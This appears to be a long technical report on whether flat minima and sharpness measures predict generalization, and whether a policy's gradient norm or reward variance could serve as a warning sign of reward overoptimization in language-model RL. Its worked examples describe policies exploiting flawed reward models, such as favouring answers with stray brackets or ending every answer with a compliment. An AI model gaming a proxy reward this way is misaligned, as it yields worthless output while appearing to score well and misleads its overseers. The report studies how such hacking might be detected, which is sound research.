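Flat minima can also generalize badly in convex problems, where the loss surface is shaped like a single bowl. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) starts from a loss in which each example is a random list of zeros and ones, with one entry per weight. A nonzero weight adds to an example's loss only if the example has a one in that weight's position.

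With 10 training examples and 1,024 weights, there is about a 63% chance that some position contains a zero in all ten examples. Setting the weight in that position to 1 doesn't affect the training loss, but it adds to the loss on about half of all new examples. Schliserman and colleagues then modify the loss so that small departures from zero add no loss, which surrounds this bad solution with a region of zero training loss. The solution is now flat but still does badly on new examples. A solution at the edge of another flat region, where a small step can raise the training loss, has zero loss on new examples.

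Schliserman and colleagues also prove that algorithms can converge to bad solutions like this one. A version of SAM that finds the exact worst point nearby at every step can converge to a flat minimum that generalizes poorly. The usual version of SAM can converge to a sharp minimum and can also generalize poorly. Ordinary gradient descent generalizes as well as possible in the same setting.

These worst-case results require the number of weights to grow exponentially with the number of training examples, and their proofs rely on particular losses and large step sizes. The results rule out a general guarantee that flat minima generalize well, but they don't show that SAM usually does worse than gradient descent.

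### Where the flattest networks provably generalize

The two counterexamples use discrete inputs. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) instead studies normally distributed inputs, with targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. Its networks have one hidden layer with at least as many units as there are training examples, so some solutions fit the training data but generalize badly.

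Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling the weights of such a bad solution can make it flatter. But Vardhan and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with n training examples, a natural class of bad solutions remains at least about √n times as sharp as the flattest solution, however their weights are rescaled. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of roughly 100.

For a somewhat narrower class of tasks, they also prove that every solution whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the minimum generalizes, if the answers contain little noise and the network can approximate the true function well. They argue that the memorizing network of Wen and colleagues depends on its discrete inputs, since each training example must be a corner of the set. This is very unlikely with their own inputs.

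The proof covers only the flattest solutions. Other flat solutions can still generalize poorly, and in practice nobody knows the minimum sharpness of a large network. Vardhan and colleagues give a good reason to think that flatness and generalization are linked for some kinds of data, but they don't give a sharpness threshold that a developer could use.

### Better networks that are sharper

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument for flat minima assumed that the task doesn't require finely tuned weights. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested what happens when it does. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other, and gradually narrowed the gap between the rings. The networks classified every test point correctly at every gap width, but they became sharper as the gap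 narrowed, because a boundary in a narrower gap leaves less room for error in the weights.

They then trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with several techniques that usually improve generalization, with ten random seeds for each. The table gives two measures of sharpness, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which don't change when we rescale whole layers. The Fisher–Rao norm reflects how the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion. Higher values of either measure mean a sharper network, despite the name "relative flatness".

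| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 100% | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.07 | 60 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest network by both measures is the least accurate, and the sharpest is the most accurate. The sharpest network also did best on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, with 71% accuracy compared with 59% for plain training.

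Part of this pattern may come from how closely the networks fit the training images. The networks trained with augmentation fit them less completely, and Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that sharpness tends to shrink as the training loss approaches zero. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping every network at about the same loss. The comparison between plain training and SAM is fairer because both reached 100% training accuracy, although their losses may still have differed. SAM doubled the relative flatness measure and raised test accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

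Sharper networks weren't always better. On CIFAR-100, weight decay made the network sharper and lowered its test accuracy from 53.0% to 52.1%. On TinyImageNet, SAM improved accuracy while making the network slightly flatter. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that the best level of sharpness depends on the task and the architecture.

### Flatness and delayed generalization

Some networks memorize their training data and only begin to do well on new data much later, a pattern known as grokking. This delay is useful for testing explanations of generalization because it separates generalizing from memorizing. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), by Han, Adilova and colleagues, uses grokking to compare relative flatness with neural collapse, the tendency of a network's internal features to form one tight cluster per class. Neural collapse tended to accompany high training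 accuracy but didn't reliably track generalization.

To test whether flatness has a causal effect on generalization, Han and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushed networks away from flat minima. This consistently delayed generalization, even in realistic networks that don't normally show grokking. They conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalization. They also note that encouraging flatness doesn't improve generalization much, so flatness might be necessary but training usually produces enough of it already.

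Opazo reran this type of experiment because the earlier ones used the upper bound on relative flatness, and softmax shifts can change that bound. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the added term were 10.6 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary ones, and they gained 11.9 points after Opazo removed the term and made scheduled changes to the optimizer. The added term clearly holds back accuracy, but the runs did not consistently memorize first and generalize later. Three of the five memorized without falling the required ten points behind the ordinary networks in test accuracy, and the other two fell that far behind without memorizing. One corrected version of the bound gave the expected pattern in only one run out of five, and another gave it in only two out of five. Opazo concludes that these experiments don't settle whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

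If flatness is necessary for generalization, the amount needed must vary widely. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments, the network with 90.8% test accuracy was about 140 times as sharp, by the relative flatness measure, as the one with 72.0%.

### How SAM can help when sharpness doesn't predict

SAM improves accuracy quite reliably. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18, it raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by 0.8 to 8.1 percentage points, whether used alone, with augmentation or with weight decay. These gains show that SAM is a useful training method, but showing that sharpness is a valid predictor of generalization requires different evidence.

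We test a method by comparing networks trained with and without it, keeping everything else the same, but a predictor has to rank networks that may differ in many ways. In one case from the CIFAR-10 results, these two kinds of comparison give opposite results on whether flatter is better. Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured how much small random changes to the weights alter the loss. By this measure, adding SAM to augmentation made the network about a third flatter, and accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.8%. But both augmented networks were around 10,000 times as sharp as the plain one, which reached only 72.0%. Ranking the three by flatness would therefore order the two augmented networks correctly but put the plain network, the least accurate, first.

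SAM may also work for reasons other than flatness. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the network with layer normalization generalized even though an equally flat memorizing solution existed. SAM also usually made the networks in the table above sharper by the two measures shown. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that SAM makes a network robust to changes in certain important directions, without necessarily lowering its overall sharpness.

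Conversely, a measure may still be a cause of good generalization even if penalizing it during training improves nothing. Jiang and colleagues point out that the optimizer may already be keeping the measure low, or that the penalty may make training harder in other ways.

### Expectations for reward training

A sharpness penalty could therefore delay overoptimization even if a policy's sharpness doesn't predict when overoptimization begins. An experiment in which the penalty helps would be good evidence for using it, but weak evidence for using the gradient norm as a warning sign.

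The supervised results suggest that sharpness is most likely to work as a warning sign among runs that follow the same recipe and differ in something like the learning rate. A developer already knows the learning rate, though, so a more useful test would follow the BERT experiment and compare runs that differ only in their random seed. Deng and colleagues found that the onset of reward hacking varies a good deal between such runs, so there is variation that sharpness might predict. Across different reward models or training methods, even the sign of the correlation is uncertain, and a threshold that works for one recipe may give false reassurance with another.

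## What flatness means for a policy trained on a reward

A policy can overoptimize its reward without showing the generalization gap that the experiments on classifiers measure. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to every answer that ends by complimenting the user, and a policy learns to end all its answers that way. The policy then earns the same proxy reward on new prompts as on its training prompts, even if its answers are worthless.

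The true reward on new prompts is the proxy reward on the training prompts minus two gaps:

- the overfitting gap: proxy reward on training prompts − proxy reward on new prompts
- the overoptimization gap: proxy reward on new prompts − true reward on new prompts.

A generalization bound such as PAC-Bayes limits the overfitting gap. The true reward doesn't appear in that gap, so the bound is the same for any true reward. It therefore provides no information about the overoptimization gap.

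In practice, the overfitting gap is often tiny. Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for six passes over a set of prompts and found nearly identical rewards on training and test prompts. They attribute this to the small number of passes, which is common practice. Such a run has almost no overfitting for flatness to reduce. Ackermann and colleagues make the same distinction, and give a separate argument for why gradient regularization should keep the proxy accurate.

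Overfitting can still cause problems earlier, when the reward model is trained. A reward model that memorizes its preference data will misjudge new outputs, and the policy can then exploit the mistakes. A flat policy doesn't correct this, because the overfitting is in the reward model's weights.

### Five surfaces that papers call flat

Papers on reward training use "flat" for at least five different things.

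| Height of the surface | What changes | What "flat" means |
|---|---|---|
| Expected proxy reward | the policy's weights | a small change to the weights costs little reward |
| Reward model's score | the output it scores | similar outputs get similar scores |
| Reward model's training loss | the reward model's weights | a small change to the weights barely worsens the fit to the preference data |
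| Probability under the policy | the output | the policy spreads its probability over many outputs |
| Expected proxy reward, far from any optimum | the policy's weights | the reward rises very slowly in training |

Ackermann and colleagues treat expected proxy reward as a function of the policy's weights. They count a maximum as flat if no change to the weights up to a given size lowers the expected reward by more than a given amount. To estimate the worst-case drop, they try 32 random changes and record the largest drop. In a model with a billion weights, 32 random changes are unlikely to include one close to the worst, so the estimate is probably closer to average-case than worst-case sharpness.

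*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applies SAM to a similar surface, but it looks for the worst change separately for each prompt, and its analysis holds a group of sampled responses fixed and varies only their probabilities. Its surface is therefore a local substitute for expected reward.

Reward sharpness, as Kim and Sim define it, is the average drop in the reward model's score when each image changes slightly in the direction that lowers the score most. The policy's weights don't appear in the formula, so the policy affects reward sharpness only through the images it generates. Text has no obvious counterpart to a small change in pixels, since even deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between answers in a language model's internal representation, where those with similar meanings should lie close together.

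### The reward model's own loss

Weight-averaged reward models (WARM) depend on the shape of the reward model's training loss. Developers train several reward models from the same initial model with different settings, then average their weights. Miao and colleagues averaged six when they compared WARM with their energy-loss penalty. Averaging can work only if the loss is still low at the averaged weights, so the trained models need to share a broad region of low loss.

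A reward model in the middle of a wide, flat region of the loss landscape will still learn a bias if the preference data favor it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests whether WARM and two other kinds of reward model can stop RLHF from amplifying a bias. During PPO, the share of biased responses rose with all three, and much faster with WARM than with the other two. All three gave biased responses higher scores than unbiased ones.

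### How peaked the outputs are

Researchers usually measure the spread of a policy's outputs by its entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens it generates, where p is the probability it gave each token. Low entropy means a few continuations get nearly all the probability. Kim and colleagues argue that looking for weights where the reward is flat also keeps the output distribution from becoming too peaked.

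Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, propose a flatness measure that depends only on the policy's distribution. They trained controllers for simulated chaotic systems and used the trace of the policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the distribution over actions changes as the weights change. They chose it for its connection to the Hessian of the objective, but the reward does not appear in the Fisher matrix.

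The kind of output determines whether a peaked policy is flat by this measure. Their controllers choose an action from a bell curve, and the Fisher information about the center of a bell curve with standard deviation σ is 1/σ², so a narrower curve is sharper. A language model instead applies softmax to scores called logits. If each complete output has its own logit, the trace of the Fisher information is 1 − Σp², which is 0.67 when three outputs are equally likely and 0.04 when one of them has 98% of the probability. The more peaked policy is flatter here, so results about flatness from robotics and control may not carry over to text.

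### A case where the surfaces disagree

Suppose a policy chooses between two wrong answers that differ only in some stray brackets. A judge model gives the plain answer a score of 1 but mistakenly gives the bracketed one a 5. The policy picks the bracketed answer with probability σ(z), where z is a single weight.

At z = 5, the policy chooses the bracketed answer 99.3% of the time and its average score is 4.97. Reducing z by 1 lowers that average by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.92 points at z = 0, where the two answers are equally likely. The expected reward has therefore become flatter over the policy's weight as the policy settled on the exploit. But the judge's score is very sharp over outputs there, since removing the brackets from the answer lowers it by 4 points.

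### Flat because there is little to learn from

The remaining kind of flatness often appears at the start of training. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for any single prompt,

gradient norm ≤ 6Lγs^(2/3),

where L is the maximum length of an output, γ limits how strongly the weights affect the logits, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own outputs. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. Training learns from differences in reward between outputs, so if all the likely outputs score about the same, the gradient is close to zero. This is true whether those outputs are all good or all bad.

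This problem appeared in three of the seven datasets in a benchmark of text-generation tasks, where many prompts had almost no spread in reward even though their average reward was poor. Reinforcement learning did little for these prompts. Optimizers that rescale the gradient don't help much, because they rescale it for the whole batch and the affected prompts still contribute far less than the others. A small amount of training beforehand to imitate good answers helps more. On some datasets, imitation training on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after imitation training on all of them.

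In their 2025 paper on reward models, Razin and colleagues show that low reward variance also makes the curvature and higher derivatives small. The surface is therefore flat for some distance around the policy, and the gradient can't suddenly grow after a few steps. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the lower bound on that time by 10.

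This flatness need not be related to accuracy, which depends only on rankings. In the first couple of passes, training on some of the proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a lower variance. Flatness also depends on the policy, since a reward model can clearly separate the likely outputs of one policy but give nearly equal scores to those of another.

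In a study that compares runs after the same number of steps, flat runs could therefore overoptimize less simply because they have learned less. This is another reason to compare runs at the same KL divergence.

### Measuring sharpness in KL divergence

Dinh and colleagues' objection applies to any measure based on distances between weights. A policy π is a probability distribution, so we can measure distances between distributions instead. We define the sharpness of π on a prompt as the largest drop in expected proxy reward among all distributions q with KL(q‖π) ≤ κ. This definition doesn't involve weights, so reparameterizing the network can't change its value.

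The drop has a simple form when κ is small. The derivation below is original to this report, but its central step is a known theorem. Let r be the proxy reward and V its variance over the policy's outputs.

1. For a given KL divergence, the distribution with the lowest expected reward is q(y) = π(y)e^(−βr(y))/Z, where β is a positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It moves probability from high-scoring outputs to low-scoring ones.
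2. When β is small, the expected reward falls by about βV, and the KL divergence is about ½β²V.
3. Setting ½β²V = κ gives β = √(2κ/V), so the largest drop is about √(2κV).

When κ is 0.01, the drop is about 0.14 if the standard deviation of the reward is 1, and about 0.035 if it is 0.25.

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proves the theorem while studying a different problem, which is how wrong a simulation's prediction could be if its assumed probabilities are slightly off. The result holds for every bounded reward that isn't constant. Lam also gives the next term, which makes the drop

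√(2κV) − κμ₃/(3V),

where μ₃ is the average cubed deviation of the reward from its mean. If a few rare outputs score far below the rest, μ₃ is negative and the true drop is larger than the simple formula suggests. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) uses the first term in reinforcement learning, to make policies robust to errors in a model of their environment.

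The measure is easy to estimate. We sample several responses to each prompt, score them, and calculate the variance. GRPO already does the sampling and scoring. If the limit κ applies to the average KL divergence over many prompts, V is the average of the variances within each prompt, so differences in score between easy and hard prompts don't affect it.

To first order, √(2κV) is also the largest possible gain in proxy reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that the formula is exact when the rewards follow a bell curve. By this measure, a sharp policy still has room to improve its score, while a flat policy's likely outputs all score about the same, which is the low-variance condition that slows learning.

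Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that the change in any other reward, such as the true one, is a covariance under the starting policy. For a small step that raises the proxy reward as efficiently as possible, their result implies that the true reward changes by about

√(2κ) × Cov(proxy, true)/√V.

If training keeps taking such steps, the true reward peaks when its covariance with the proxy, over the policy's current outputs, falls to zero. Sharpness gives only V. It could still help predict the peak if V and the covariance tend to change together, but nothing in the formula implies that they do.

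### Policies that can't reach every distribution

The formula assumes that the policy can move to any nearby distribution, but a network can reach only the distributions that its weights allow. A small change v to the weights produces a KL divergence of about ½vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher matrix, an approximation that *Compatible Natural Gradient Policy Search* (2019) calls well known. If g is the gradient of the expected reward, the largest drop becomes

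√(2κ gᵀF⁻¹g).

The quantity gᵀF⁻¹g is the part of V that a linear regression can explain by predicting an output's reward from the gradient of its log-probability, so it is at most V. Lam likewise finds that the unrestricted result is an upper limit on the effect of changing a model's parameters when both use KL divergence as the distance.

For example, suppose three outputs have proxy rewards 0, 1 and 3 and are equally likely, and the policy's only weight is the logit of the middle output. Raising that logit lowers the expected reward slightly, because 1 is a little below the average of the other two rewards. With κ = 0.01, the largest drop in expected reward is about 0.03, compared with about 0.18 for a policy that could reach any distribution. The first policy is about five times as flat, even though the outputs and rewards are the same.

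The restricted measure is still invariant to smooth changes of coordinates. F⁻¹g is the natural gradient, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that its direction doesn't depend on how the policy is parameterized. F⁻¹g is much harder to calculate than V. The survey describes a method that avoids writing out F, but Razin and colleagues consider natural gradients impractical for large language models.

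Estimating the restricted measure from a small sample also fails. A language model has far more weights than any practical sample has responses, so the regression can usually fit every sampled reward exactly, which makes the estimate equal to V.

Training methods also gain less reward than they could at a given KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods with the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence, on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n sampling came close to this maximum, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it. The variance formula is therefore best read as a limit on how much the reward could change nearby, not as a forecast of the next training step.

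### A flat policy with a bad output

The KL-based measure avoids the problem of rescaled weights, but a policy can be flat by this measure and still be bad. The following example is also an original calculation. A softmax policy has one logit for each of three outputs:

| Output | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | −2 |

The proxy is right about A and B but badly overrates C. Compare a policy that chooses all three equally often with one that has settled on C:

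| | Uniform policy | Policy settled on C |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 |
| Expected proxy reward | 1.33 | 2.95 |
| Gradient norm | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation of proxy reward | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| Largest drop for κ = 0.01 (exact) | 0.175 | 0.059 |
| Expected true reward | −0.33 | −1.95 |

The gradient with respect to each output's logit is the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. For the policy that settled on C, either the probability or the difference is small for every output, so the gradient is almost zero. This policy is about 12 times as flat by the gradient norm and 3 times as flat by the KL-based measure, but its true reward is far lower.

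Suppose C's true reward were 3, matching the proxy. Only the last row of the table would change, and the true reward would rise from 1.33 to 2.95. The gradient norm and the KL-based measure depend only on the policy and the proxy, so they are the same whether the policy has learned to give the best answer or the worst.

A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove that a policy trained with such a penalty is also the best policy for a worst-case reward, chosen by an adversary who is penalized for moving it away from the original. With an entropy penalty on the policy, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially with how much the adversary lowers the reward, so the policy is well protected only against rewards fairly close to the proxy. In the three-output example, the true reward for C is 5 points below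 the proxy. With a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the uniform policy, the best policy chooses C 84% of the time and has a true reward of −1.57.

### What happens on the way there

Defenders of the gradient norm can fairly reply to this example that real language models don't put 98% of their probability on one output, and that a warning sign needs to change when hacking begins, not after it is complete.

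Razin and colleagues support the point about determinism, saying in both their 2023 and 2025 papers that language models rarely produce near-deterministic distributions. But training pushes models in that direction. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that many common algorithms naturally reduce entropy during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes runs with rule-based rewards in which entropy eventually falls to a very low level. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), the responses in a GRPO group then become so alike that their relative scores carry little information, and training stalls.

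A policy can also be flat without being deterministic, as long as its likely outputs earn similar proxy rewards. The policy that ends every answer with a compliment could write thousands of different answers and still have a reward variance near zero.

The point about timing is stronger. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs, the gradient norm rose as the policy began to exploit its judge. The same thing can happen with three outputs if the policy rarely chooses C at first. The table below starts from probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and shows the policy with the highest proxy reward at each KL divergence from that starting point.

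| KL from start | Probability of C | Proxy reward | True reward | Gradient norm | Standard deviation of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 0.06 | 4% | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 0.24 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.76 | 25% | 1.36 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.75 | 49% | 1.93 | −0.54 | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| 3.78 | 89% | 2.77 | −1.66 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 4.45 | 98% | 2.97 | −1.95 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

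The true reward rises at first, because the policy learns to prefer B to A, and then falls as the policy shifts to C. The gradient norm rises during this shift, but the warning comes late. At a KL of 0.24, when the true reward has already passed its peak, the norm is still slightly below its starting value. By the time it is clearly higher, most of the true reward is gone. The norm then drops almost to zero, so a developer who measured it only for the final policy would see nothing wrong.

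The standard deviation starts to rise earlier, but it is 0.65 at both the best policy in the table and one of the worst. A rise in either measure also doesn't identify an exploit, because both would rise and fall in the same way if C were an excellent answer that really was worth 3. With a real model, the timing will depend on how often the policy finds the exploit and how much the proxy overrates it, so only experiments can show whether the gradient norm tends to rise early enough to be useful.

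### The scale of the reward

Multiplying every proxy reward by a positive constant c doesn't change how the reward model ranks outputs, but it multiplies the gradient norm, the Hessian's eigenvalues, worst-case sharpness and the KL-based measure by c, and the variance by c². If a judge used a scale from 10 to 50 instead of 1 to 5, every policy trained on its scores would be ten times as sharp. Adding a constant to all the rewards changes none of these measures.

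The reward's scale also affects training with a gradient penalty. Multiplying the reward by c multiplies the penalty by c², because the penalty uses the squared gradient. With c = 10, a gradient penalty tuned on the original reward model would be ten times as strong relative to the rescaled reward, and a KL penalty would be a tenth as strong. An experiment that compares the two penalties therefore has to retune both for each reward model.

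When a reward model is trained on preferences, the scale of its scores has some meaning, because the Bradley–Terry loss ties the gap between two scores to the probability that one response is preferred over the other. But an overconfident reward model spreads its scores too widely, and scores from judges and rules have no natural unit.

One solution is to divide all rewards by a number computed once, before training. This number is the standard deviation of the proxy reward within each prompt under the starting policy, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. The division cancels the units, so in the example that begins with a uniform policy, the standard deviation goes from 1 to 0.29 whatever scale the proxy uses. Comparisons between reward models should use the same starting policy and prompts, because the divisor depends on both.

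Standard GRPO recalculates the divisor during training, dividing the rewards in each group of responses by that group's own standard deviation. The standard deviation then becomes 1 for every group whose rewards differ, so the KL-based measure is always about √(2κ) and no longer provides a signal. The gradient norm still falls between the uniform policy and the one settled on C, but by a factor of 3.4 instead of 12. Kim and colleagues use this normalization and Ackermann and colleagues use a version of GRPO without it, so the gradient norms in their experiments are not directly comparable.

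Changing a reward model's units cannot correct for differences in how it spaces its scores. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale. The true reward then had a variance of 0.256 over the starting policy's outputs, while a version with its scores squeezed closer together had a variance of 0.111. By the KL-based measure, the same policy is about a third flatter under the squeezed version, although both rewards rank the outputs identically.

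## The argument that a flat optimum means an accurate reward

A policy can be flat and still have settled on a bad output, so flatness can imply an accurate reward only under further assumptions. Ackermann and colleagues set out such assumptions and offer a proof. Ideally, they would train a policy to maximize

proxy reward − γ × (Bradley–Terry loss of the proxy on the policy's current outputs),

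which would steer the policy towards outputs that the proxy judges correctly. But calculating that loss requires new preference labels throughout training. They replace it with the squared norm of the policy gradient, which requires no labels, and use the proof to justify the replacement.

The proof has three steps. First, a gradient penalty leads to a flat maximum. Second, small changes to the output at a flat maximum lower the reward only slightly, so similar outputs rarely get very different scores. Third, if true quality varies smoothly and two similar outputs do get very different scores, the proxy reward is wrong for at least one of them.

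### Flat rewards in robot control

Lee and Yoon (2025) draw the link between weights and outputs in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, for policies that choose continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints. They call a maximum flat if no change to the weights of length E or less alters the expected total reward, and argue that a policy at such a maximum also keeps its reward when something disturbs its actions. In a small navigation task, an agent trained with PPO took the shortest path, close to two obstacles, where a slight disturbance could cause a collision. An agent trained with PPO and SAM stayed farther from the obstacles.

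Their main experiments use three simulated robots, with five random seeds for each method. The table shows the average reward with and without random noise (standard deviation 0.2) added to the actions.

| Robot | Training | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Reward without noise | Reward with noise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 15,193 | 4,758 | 1,469 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | PPO and SAM | 276 | 6,523 | 4,949 | 76% |
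| Hopper | PPO | 131 | 3,217 | 1,467 | 46% |
| Hopper | PPO and SAM | 81 | 3,766 | 2,312 | 61% |
| Walker2d | PPO | 7,240 | 4,883 | 607 | 12% |
| Walker2d | PPO and SAM | 272 | 5,129 | 2,033 | 40% |

For each robot, the flatter policy, as measured by the eigenvalue, kept more of its reward. This didn't hold across robots. The PPO policy for Hopper was flatter than the SAM policy for HalfCheetah but lost a larger share of its reward.

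SAM also helped when the robot changed. With a torso 20% heavier, the Walker2d reward fell from 4,957 to 782 with PPO, but stayed above 5,200 with SAM. A method that trains against an adversary lost only 50 points in the same test, although it started lower, at 4,393. On Hopper, a SAM radius of 0.01 worked best, while 0.005 gave little benefit and 0.05 made training unstable.

Lee and Yoon report similar results for TRPO, an older relative of PPO. But all 12 of their figures for plain TRPO under changed mass and friction are identical to those for PPO. This looks like a copying error, so those results don't count as separate support.

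The experiment closest to reward overoptimization added random noise to the rewards during training. On HalfCheetah, the noise lowered PPO's score by 1,132 points and the SAM version's by 540. But the noise had a mean of zero, so it favored no particular behavior. Overoptimization requires errors that consistently favor certain outputs, as Gao and colleagues showed in their analysis of independent noise. Lee and Yoon's theory covers changes to actions, and they describe its extension to changes to rewards as informal.

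### Does a gradient penalty lead to a flat maximum?

Ackermann and colleagues support the first link by citing Barrett and Dherin and repeating Zhao and colleagues' argument that a small gradient means a flat surface. That argument fails because the gradient at one point doesn't determine the gradient nearby.

A better reason to expect a penalty to favor flat optima is that, as *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) notes, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η can settle only where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is below 2/η. For the loss ½λx², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, so the size of x shrinks only if λ is less than 2/η. Otherwise, each step overshoots the minimum by at least as much as the last.

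A gradient penalty of strength γ changes the factor to 1 − η(λ + γλ²). The penalty is zero at the bottom of the valley, but it still makes sharp valleys less stable. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, the largest curvature at which training can settle falls from 200 to 100. These numbers are for plain gradient descent and don't apply to Adam, which rescales the steps and is what developers usually use to train language models.

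The benefit of a penalty also depends on the network. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) compares image classifiers that use ReLU units with ones that use GELU units, a smoothed version of ReLU. Both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet without a penalty. As the penalty grew stronger, accuracy rose with GELU and fell with ReLU.

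Dauphin and colleagues argue that the penalty acts through the Hessian, part of which depends on the second derivative of the units. For ReLU, this derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, so the penalty carries almost no information about what happens when a unit switches on or off. Language models often use smooth units, which should help. But the researchers measured test accuracy, so we can't tell from their result how flat the networks became.

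### From weights to actions

Lee and Yoon's definition of flatness is too strict for the policies in their proof, which add normally distributed noise to a mean action. In a one-step task with a bounded reward, averaging over this noise makes the expected reward so smooth that it can't be constant over a small ball of mean actions unless it is constant over all of them. A task could therefore have a flat maximum only if every action were equally good. Ackermann and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the expected reward to fall by up to some amount h within a ball of weights.

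The proof then uses the Jacobian, J, a table of how much each component of the mean action changes with each weight. A small weight change v moves the mean action by about Jv. Both papers give the radius D of the action changes that the policy can withstand as

D ≤ ‖J‖E, plus terms of order E²,

where ‖J‖ is the largest singular value of J, the furthest that a weight change of length 1 can move the action.

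This is an upper limit on D, but a guarantee requires a lower limit. Lee and Yoon show that no weight change in the ball moves the action by more than about ‖J‖E. They then conclude that the policy can withstand every action change of that size. This doesn't follow, because the weights may be unable to produce some of those changes.

For example, suppose an action has two components, and a weight change of length 1 can move the first by 10 but the second by only 0.1. With E = 0.1, the ball of weights covers shifts of up to 1 in the first component and 0.01 in the second. Suppose also that the reward doesn't depend on the first component and falls by 5a² when the second shifts by a. No weight change in the ball lowers the reward by more than 0.0005, so the maximum looks very flat, but shifting the second component by 1 lowers the reward by 5. The flatness guarantees a small drop only for action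 shifts within a radius of the smallest singular value of J times E, which is 0.01 here, while ‖J‖E is 1.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that J has full row rank, meaning that the weights can move the mean action in every direction. Its smallest singular value is then above zero but can still be tiny. Using that value repairs the link but gives a much weaker guarantee. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) says it is often challenging to work out what flat weights imply for a network's function. It also cites a supervised-learning result of the kind needed here, in which flat minima limit how steeply the function varies with its input.

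This link has a second gap. The proof averages the drop in reward over all prompts, but the next step treats that average as a limit on the drop for any single prompt. If the average drop over 100 prompts is 0.05, the reward could fall by 5 points on one prompt and stay the same on the other 99. It could fall further on that prompt if the reward rose on others. An exploit that works on only a few prompts could therefore be sharp without affecting the average much.

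The definition used by Kim and colleagues, which averages the worst drop for each prompt, would mostly close this gap. These drops cannot be negative, so if they average 0.05, at most 10% of prompts can have a drop of 0.5 or more.

### When similar outputs get very different scores

Ackermann and colleagues call a policy pairwise robust if it rarely produces two outputs for the same prompt that lie within a distance δ of each other but have proxy scores that differ by more than K. To bound how often the policy produces such pairs, they assume that the proxy is β-smooth, meaning its slope changes by at most β per unit of distance between outputs.

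The argument first limits the proxy's slope at the mean action to

G = h/D + βD/2 + βm,

where m is the average length of the policy's random noise. Moving away from the mean action can increase the slope by at most β per unit of distance, so the slope stays below K/δ within a radius of

r = (K/δ − G)/β.

At least one output in a sharp pair must fall outside this radius, so the probability of a sharp pair is at most twice the probability that the noise is longer than r.

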